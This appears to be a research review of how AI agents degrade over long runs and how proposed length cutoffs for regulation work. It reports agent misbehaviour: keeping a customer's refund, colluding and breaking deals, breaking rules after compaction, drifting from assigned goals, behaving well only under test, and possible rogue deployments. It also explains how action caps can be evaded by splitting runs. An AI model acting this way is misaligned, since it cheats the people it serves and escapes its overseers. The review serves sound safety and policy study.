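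Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the 80% horizon on a METR-style curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task could produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao found no sign in METR's repeated runs that failure rates fall within tasks. For some of the strongest models, the rates seemed to rise, but this result disappeared in the newer data when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

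Even this analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. The 24-step chains were identical to the first half of the 48-step chains, and the model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

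The extra work therefore made steps harder even before the model reached it. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on the first model, where they added only 144 tokens, and about half of it on the second. When Zhao asked for the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. The experiment shows that an agent may fail more in long tasks for reasons unrelated to how long it has been running, but it involved no tools and only two small models, so it cannot measure how large the effect is for agents.

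A curve averaged over many tasks could also hide abrupt changes in behaviour. If an agent broke down suddenly but at a different point in each task, such as after two hours in one and six in another, the average would still decline smoothly. Finding an abrupt change requires experiments that lengthen the same kind of task step by step.

### Lengthening a simple task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task in which length is almost the only difficulty. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It needs no plan or outside knowledge.

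If accuracy per step is a constant p, the half-life formula gives a 50% horizon of (ln 0.5)/(ln p) steps. An accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test makes the horizon ten times as long. The models tested did not keep a constant accuracy, however. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

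To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history before turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because of the longer context. This loss almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the more mistakes every one of these models made, and larger size did not help. The researchers call this self-conditioning, since the model continues the pattern of its own earlier errors.

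Under self-conditioning, the chance of an error depends on the mistakes already made in the run, whereas in the constant-rate model it is fixed. Two runs that have both reached turn 100 can therefore have different prospects if one contains more mistakes. Performance still declines gradually, because each error makes the next somewhat more likely and no particular turn starts the process.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was all correct or all wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the software removes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that do not reason first, so a harness can lessen a weakness that originates in the model.

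Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and other models answering without reasoning managed at most about six. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Any threshold set at a fixed number of steps in 2025 would have separated models released within months of one another.

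### Sharp drops on longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, report a more abrupt change. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's failed attempts do not make a task longer. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

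Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in levels and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In every domain, success fell sharply beyond some level rather than evenly. Success collapsed very early on web tasks and declined with even small extensions on robot tasks, while agents maintained moderate performance on operating system and database tasks until later levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that no universal breaking point exists. They use the term for a region of the curve of success against task length that depends on both the model and the domain.

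The drops may be less abrupt than they look. The charts plot success against the level of extension, but the amount of work in a level varies. Website and robot tasks are extended by combining several whole tasks, while operating system and database tasks are extended by inserting extra steps into a single task. One more level could mean eight more actions on a shopping site but only one or two permission checks in an operating system. That difference alone could make agents seem to break down earlier on websites. A steady decline per action would also look sudden if later levels added more actions than earlier ones.

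A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72% arose while the agent was carrying out the task, from causes such as poor planning, misread instructions and earlier mistakes that the agent built on. The rest involved false assumptions or lost information. Wang and colleagues distinguish losing information that no longer fits in the context, a limit the harness has to manage, from ignoring instructions that are still there. Ignoring instructions is a failure of the model and can become gradually more common as the context fills.

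### A simulated year of business

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a business going. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original 2025 study as finding large differences in how well models followed a complex goal over a long period.

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and uses many millions of tokens. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

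TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a newer test in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This August result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models ran competing machines and could email one another. Opus 5's balance is still less than a fifth of the human estimate.

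These scores reveal little about whether an agent's behaviour changes partway through a run, because a low balance could come from an agent that lost track of its task in September or from one that negotiated badly all year. Some of the reported misbehaviour also came from pursuing the goal too literally, not from losing track of it. TechRadar describes Claude agreeing to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then keeping the money because "every dollar matters". A weekly record of profits and mistakes, compared across the five runs, would be more informative than the final balance.

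### Goal drift

An agent may also remain competent but gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this goal drift in agents that managed a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They measured drift as the drop in the share of investment that went to stocks suited to the agent's goal, compared with a run without competing influences. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2.

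In one experiment, an agent received emails and news articles over 30 trading quarters that encouraged it to change course. When its goal was profit and the instruction was plain, drift scores reached between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal greatly reduced the scores.

Another experiment tested the effect of length more directly by having agents pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain value. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64, which took over 90,000 tokens. Agents more often failed to sell their old stocks than bought unsuitable new ones.

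Arike and colleagues then tested the effect of the amount of text separately from that of its content. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences but kept the conversation's structure, drift grew with the number of these responses. This suggests that agents drift because they copy a pattern of past behaviour, much as in self-conditioning. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Drift increased with the number of examples of the old behaviour, and the published results show no common length at which it began.

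On the original pressure test, Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 quarters in newer models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their instruction was stricter than the original study's, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the wording alone does not explain the improvement.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over a run from a weaker one. After GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the version with a temporary goal, more models recovered after a first phase of 16 quarters than after one of 32, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently after 32. Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

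A model can therefore show drift in its first action if the harness gives it a bad history. This can happen when operators replace an agent's model but keep its records. The length of a run is also distinct from the length of the history that influences it, since a two-minute run can start with months of records that contain another model's mistakes.

### Rules lost in compaction

Compaction is the best candidate for an abrupt change, because it alters the agent's context between one model call and the next. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) studied what happens to rules when a harness summarises the history. In one scenario, an agent learns early on that it must not email anyone outside the company. It then does a series of harmless tasks before a user asks it to send something to an outside address.

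The study tested seven models on nine rules in 1,323 runs. No agent broke a rule while it was in the context. After a single compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. For comparison, agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of runs.

The failures depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In a wider set of tests on five of the models, agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it. Chen also checked whether a long context alone could explain the failures. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

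One model can write the summary and another can act on it, so Chen tried different pairs of models. The table shows how often agents broke an organisation's own rules, which they would have no reason to follow if the organisation had not set them.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
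| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed reliable mainly because of the summaries it wrote. When it acted on another model's summary, it broke the rules about half the time. With a ready-made summariser from LangMem, a memory library, violations reached 70%. A newer model might write better summaries, but replacing only the model that acts would not solve the problem.

Changes to the harness can prevent these violations. The violation rate fell to zero when the harness copied the rules back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. It was also zero when the harness always kept the oldest part of the conversation, which contained the rule, or when the rule was in a protected system message. These remedies work only for rules that someone has identified in advance, but an agent may also lose an observation whose importance nobody recognised until later.

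The effect appears when a run crosses a limit, but its size varies smoothly with the harness's settings. As Chen reduced the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction had a larger effect, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. That total is what we would expect if each round had an independent chance of about 32% of causing a violation. If that is roughly what happens, the constant-failure model applies again to runs with many compactions, with each compaction counted as one step.

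Chen deliberately used requests likely to make the agent break the rule and very short summaries, so ordinary failure rates may be much lower. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for organisations' own policies, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data.

### Runs that stop making progress

Some agents keep running long after they stop making progress. Two examples described earlier are the billion-token research run and the agent that fell into idle loops after a few hours.

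A flat score is weak evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed. A record of the best result so far is always flat after the last improvement, and people also find fewer improvements once they have tried the obvious ideas. The near-absence of tool calls at the end of the research run is better evidence, because it shows that those agents had stopped trying things. But neither case shows that other agents would stall after the same number of tokens or hours, and the two cases differ too much to suggest a common threshold.

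Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly tended to wrap up work early as its context window filled. The tendency came from the model, although context resets in the harness could prevent it. A cutoff between short and long runs based on this tendency would have become obsolete with the next model, which largely lacked it.

### Why the breaks do not share a length

A break in behaviour could justify a general cutoff only if it occurred at a similar run length in many systems, and compaction does not. If a harness compacts the history at 200,000 tokens, an agent that adds 20,000 tokens an hour while it waits for experiments reaches the limit after ten hours, while one that reads large log files at 400,000 tokens an hour reaches it in 30 minutes. Doubling the limit would double both times without any change to the model or the task.

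The other effects depend on what the history contains. Self-conditioning occurs only when the history includes earlier mistakes, and goal drift grew with examples of the wrong behaviour. A long run with no mistakes may therefore be less affected than a short one with early mistakes. Hours would be a useful substitute for the length and content of the history only among agents that accumulate text and errors at similar rates.

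The effects that remain are also hard to attribute. Chen and colleagues list measuring how much of long-run ability comes from the model and how much from the harness as an open problem. They also list as open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. A developer can still look for an abrupt change in one particular system's behaviour as runs get longer. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance, using tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way. Adding checkpoints just before and after each compaction would show whether failures cluster around compactions or build up steadily between them.

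## Where have cutoffs been drawn, and how are they justified?

Agents do not start to behave differently at any common length of run, so anyone who divides short runs from long ones needs some other reason for putting the line where they do. Researchers, evaluators and policy writers have drawn such lines anyway. Four questions help in judging them:

1. Can people outside the company check which side of the line an agent is on?
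2. Does anything real change at the line, either in the agent or in what it needs?
3. Can a developer get round it by splitting one run into many?
4. Will it still be useful once agents have improved?

### Fixed durations

The simplest cutoff is a number of hours or days. The table collects figures from papers, companies and evaluators.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it measures | Reason for the figure |
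|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Osmani's second sense of "long-running" | Clock time | None |
| Days or weeks | Nijkamp and colleagues' description of long work | Clock time | None, and they replace it with resource limits |
| 8 hours | METR's group of longest tasks | Human working time | None, but it matches a working day |
| 16 hours | METR's chart | Human working time | Measurements above it are unreliable |
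| 20 hours | METR's assessment of an OpenAI model | Human working time | A judgement about risk |
| 30 hours | Anthropic's claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clock time | None, since it reports what a model did |

The 16-hour figure has the clearest justification, but it describes METR's test, not the agents, so harder tasks would change it even if the models stayed the same. The table also mixes clock time with human working time, so its figures can't be put on one scale.

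Clock time is easy to understand but also easy to manipulate. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user objected to Anthropic's 30-hour claim, arguing that anyone could keep even GPT-3 "working continuously" for 30 hours by limiting how many tokens it produces per hour. A developer who wanted to stay under a limit could shorten a run by using more agents. In the automated research runs described earlier, going from one worker agent to fifteen cut the elapsed time about sevenfold. The same change would cut a 70-hour run to ten hours without removing any work. A developer could also stop the agent after 23 hours, save its notes and start it again.

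Perhaps for these reasons, general classifications of agents mostly leave out duration. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed describing agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The same year, Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. An agent at the highest level might run for a minute or a month. The first AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents in use, has an entry for how each system handles reasoning, planning and memory, but no standard entry for how long it runs.

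### When the work outlasts a resource

Nijkamp and colleagues compare the length of the work with four limits: how much fits in the context window, how long a process lasts, how often a person attends, and how often some component fails. When the work no longer fits in the context window, the agent has to act on summaries. When the work outlasts the process, a new process must be able to rebuild everything from files. When it continues between a person's visits, the agent needs its own schedule and instructions for the person's absence. When components are likely to fail before the work ends, the harness has to detect the failures and recover by itself.

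Their ten-day project provides realistic numbers for two of these limits. The agent ran on its own clock for eight of the ten days, or 192 hours, and had 47 context resets, about one every four hours. Some resets were deliberate, so the context window was not always full when they happened. A person attended once a day. Suppose also that each process lasts 12 hours and that some component fails every 60 hours. The table shows how often jobs of different lengths would reach each limit.

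| Length of job | Context resets, every 4 hours | New processes, every 12 hours | Human checks, every 24 hours | Component failures, every 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 192 hours | 47 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The two-hour job needs nothing special. The ten-hour job needs good summaries. The 30-hour job must also survive restarts and a day without its owner, and the 192-hour job must also handle component failures. These four cutoffs depend on the equipment. With a context window four times as large, the ten-hour job would cross none of them. On a server that fails every three hours, component failures would become a problem before the context window did.

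Human attention differs from the other limits because checking more often usually makes a job easier, whereas shorter-lived contexts, processes or components make it harder. Someone who checks every five minutes during a one-hour job makes 11 checks, compared with seven in the 192-hour job, but supervises the agent far more closely. The useful figure is therefore how much the agent does between checks, not the ratio of the job's length to the interval between checks.

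A budget can also limit how long an agent runs. Nijkamp and colleagues point out that dividing the budget by the hourly cost of the most capable model gives the longest run that model can do alone. With $6,000 and a model that costs $50 an hour, that is 120 hours. To run longer, the agent has to pass work to cheaper models. In their own project, 86% of the spending on worker sessions went to the cheaper kind.

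Resource limits are the best cutoffs for designing a harness because something definite happens at each one. Restarting the agent does not avoid them, as long as the designer measures the whole job. They are less suitable for regulation because an outsider would need the developer's logs to count context resets, and because Nijkamp and colleagues require the work to be much longer than each limit without saying how much longer.

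### Ladders in place of one line

Ngo (2023) argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be treated as a spectrum, because a single yes-or-no cutoff becomes less useful as systems approach it. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The definition does not limit the AI's time.

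A one-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia questions, and a one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text. At one hour, the tasks include taking exams, writing short articles and doing most tasks in office jobs. At one day, they include negotiating business deals and running scientific experiments, and at one month, founding a startup or writing an operating system. The scale stops at one year because Ngo thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. For superhuman systems, Ngo specifies both the length of time and the number of people they can beat. A superintelligence would typically outperform all eight billion people working together for a year.

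Ngo gives several reasons for expecting longer tasks to be harder for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for humans. As an episode gets longer, a model also moves further from the situations it was trained on. Training on long tasks takes more computing power, and it produces less data because each attempt takes longer.

In the comments, one reader objected that the length of a task matters less than what a person does during it. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor may both take a month, but the designer has to build up a set of concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. The reader expected that language models would soon be able to write the summary but would never be able to design the sensor. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together in time than people would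 expect without the framework.

The same reader pointed out that an expert's one-second answer may depend on years of study. For example, the physicist Ed Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions that a particular expert has been studying, and that a task of spending a month researching a new sensor requires a one-month AGI. This reply is reasonable, but it requires somebody to decide how much preparation counts as part of each task.

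In 2023 Ngo guessed very roughly that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every 5.4 months. At that rate, AI would stay coherent over several days in six or seven years. Models completed week-long tasks on METR's benchmark in about half that time, but this does not make them one-week AGIs, because Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and METR tests mostly software work. Nobody has tested a model on anything close to the range of tasks in Ngo's definition.

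An earlier ladder, in Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured a different quantity, "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, or seconds of experience at human speed. She used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and the estimate depended heavily on it. The effective horizon can be shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to win with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

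Cotra's formula for the total training computation was

C = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation per subjective second, H is the horizon length, and KP^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs. All else equal, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation. Cotra split the possible horizons into three categories.

| Category | Range of horizon lengths | Median horizon | Median training computation, in operations |
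|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

(The original gives the lower end of the long category as 8.8 hours. This must be a slip, because that range would not have a median of one year.)

The scale starts at one second because that was close to the shortest horizons in use at the time, and it ends at 32 years because that is longer than early humans needed to grow up and have children. Cotra drew the cutoffs in between "somewhat arbitrarily", so that each category would span a factor of 1,000.

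A system that learns skills over many time scales may not fit any one category. Cotra considered a case where a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest time scale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%. Changing the mixture can therefore move a system from the short category to the long one.

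A later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), concludes that the short category has been ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours. This conclusion confuses METR's measure of task length with Cotra's training horizon. If a model trained mostly on short tasks can complete long ones, that is evidence that short training horizons may be enough. The review argues more convincingly that the choice of category made little difference to the forecast. A much larger error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate turned out to be about 200%.

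### A legal line around long-term planning

The cutoffs discussed so far were drawn to describe or forecast. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose one with legal force. They would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (Cohen et al., 2024) defines a long-term planning agent as "an algorithm designed to produce plans" that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition concerns how far ahead the agent is designed to plan, not how long it runs. A summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, blurs this distinction by describing agents capable of "strategic thought and action over extended periods".

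Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent that maximises reward over a long period has an incentive to remove humans from the process, because humans might withhold the reward. They do not expect tests to reveal this incentive. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained that an agent able to recognise a test would behave well until the test was over. Such tests might work for years on weaker systems and then fail on the first one that recognised them.

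Cohen and colleagues do not say how long a "long" horizon is. This matters less because the ban would cover only agents that could also escape human control. To identify those agents, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. A limit on training computation would be a crude way to exempt weaker systems. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. The rule would still catch some harmless agents, and Cohen was not optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary, but argued that governments could not safely wait for one.

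A company would still need to know what counts as long. Suppose it trains a very capable agent on tasks that last a month, the longest that Rohin Shah expects companies to use. The definition does not settle whether this agent would be legal. A regulator could set the line at 30 days, but the company could then train on 29-day tasks. An agent's goals may also extend beyond its training period. Outsiders could not check whether a company had followed the rule without details of the training.

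Cohen has also designed an agent whose horizon ends at an event rather than after a set number of hours. The agent works with a person inside a sealed room and is trained to value only reward from the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent can't affect the outside world until the episode is over, when its reward can no longer change, so it has no reason to try to influence anything outside. The boundary is definite, but the sealed room makes the agent awkward to use, since it can't deal directly with customers or markets.

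### A cap on autonomous actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific measure of danger, training computation. Much of an agent's ability may come from the computation it does while working, which a training limit misses. Limiting that computation would be difficult because it is not always clear what counts as a single run. An agent can store the results of one run for use in another, and a different agent may later retrieve them without information about where they came from.

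Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. The limit would rise to T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would tell the regulator which actions their agent can take, how they count those actions, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached the limit would have to shut down or continue under careful human supervision. This limit is similar to the interval between human checks in Nijkamp and colleagues' framework, but it is measured in actions instead of hours.

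The cap has an advantage over rules based on the state of the world, because a developer knows which actions an agent has taken but cannot observe everything they affect. However, the evidence it requires would be very hard to collect. If an agent can choose among 100 actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten, too many for any developer to test. Even with a sample, a developer would need about three million runs without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in one. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

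The count also depends on what a developer calls an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software. An agent could then perform a thousand operations as one action by writing a script and running it with a single command. Several agents could also split the work so that each stays under the cap. Osogami would count the connected actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The combined count would also have to include successive runs of an agent that stops just below the cap and leaves a file for its next run.

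### METR's hours in risk assessments

In November 2025, METR used a time horizon in judging whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models developed from it over the next six months, could lead to catastrophe. METR considered the dangers that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, or acquire the resources to operate independently and evade shutdown.

METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected the horizon forward many times, using different plausible growth rates and allowing for OpenAI having had similar models before the release. A pessimistic projection, higher than 97.5% of the others, reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of projecting the trend would give a horizon below 20 hours, and it judged even 20 hours too low for either danger.

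Part of the argument is that if reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, the agent cannot make that person more than ten times as fast, even if it writes the code instantly. A larger speed-up would require agents whose work people hardly have to check. METR expected agents with the projected horizon to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks, and noted that agents usually do worse on messy real work than on benchmarks.

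This argument supports METR's view that 20 hours was safe, but it doesn't show where danger would begin. METR was therefore willing to clear a model below 20 hours, but didn't treat that level as a trigger for action. The model's developer can't avoid the cutoff by splitting a run into shorter ones, because it is based on the model's ability to complete whole tasks. But a company might still complete a much larger project by dividing it into tasks that each take less than 20 hours.

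METR would also have had trouble detecting a model that reached the 20-hour line. To estimate the longest time horizon its tests could measure, it combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This hypothetical composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seemingly faulty tasks excluded. METR treated these figures as rough minimums for the range of its tests, but the limit it later put on its chart, 16 hours, was still below the line.

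By November 2026, models had reportedly reached a time horizon of a working week on METR's new tasks, about twice the 20-hour level. The old argument for their safety therefore no longer applies, though passing 20 hours does not show that they are dangerous, because METR never claimed that danger starts there.

Even a well-chosen cutoff for one risk may be too high for another. The November assessment, for example, largely left out sabotage within AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. At the time, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, although the companies' internal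 models may have been more capable.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

If a limit is m times today's horizon, and the horizon doubles every d months, models will pass the limit after

d × log₂ m months

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a limit set at eight times today's horizon after three doublings, or 10.8 months. Passing a law could easily take longer. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, models would reach the same limit in 21 months.

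Even a much higher limit would soon be out of date. Agents would pass a limit of 100 times today's horizon in about two years. To last five years, the limit would have to be about 100,000 times today's horizon of roughly 40 hours, which is around 2,000 years of one person's work. It is doubtful that indivisible tasks of that length exist. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies reach the limit of how much computing power they can shift to reinforcement learning. METR's latest results do not yet show a slowdown.

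Whether this is a problem depends on what the limit is for. A limit that triggers extra safety checks is supposed to be reached, and the checks can continue afterwards. A limit meant to separate unusual agents from ordinary ones stops working once most new agents are above it.

Limits in clock time go out of date for a different reason: as agents get faster, the same limit allows more work. An agent that works at five times human speed can do 40 hours of human work in eight hours. If the next version is twice as fast, it can do 80.

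### Comparing the cutoffs

The table applies the four questions to each kind of cutoff.

| Cutoff | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track a real change? | Can splitting evade it? | Does it stay useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock time | Often | No | Yes | No, because agents get faster |
| Four resource limits | Only with the developer's logs | Yes, in what the harness needs | Not if the whole job counts | Yes, although the hours change |
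| Ngo's t-AGI | Only in part | No, it is a gradual scale | Partly, by dividing projects | Yes, up to one year |
| Cotra's horizon lengths | Only with training details | No, the inner lines are arbitrary | Not by splitting runs | For forecasting, but not as a rule |
| Long-term planning agents | Only with training details | Plausibly, in the agent's incentives | Not by splitting runs | Yes, if somebody defines "long" |
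| Osogami's cap on actions | With access to action logs | Unknown | Yes, unless linked runs count together | Yes, if evidence keeps pace |
| METR's 20 hours | Yes, within the range of the tests | Not at a known point | Partly, by dividing projects | No, models passed it within about a year |

Clock time is the easiest cutoff to check and to evade. A regulator could close the most obvious loophole by adding up all runs that share saved state, so that ten 23-hour runs using the same notes would count as 230 hours. This would require access to the agent's records as well as its running times. Under this rule, the morning agent, which runs for two minutes a day, would also reach a 24-hour limit after about two years, even though its runs had become no longer or riskier.
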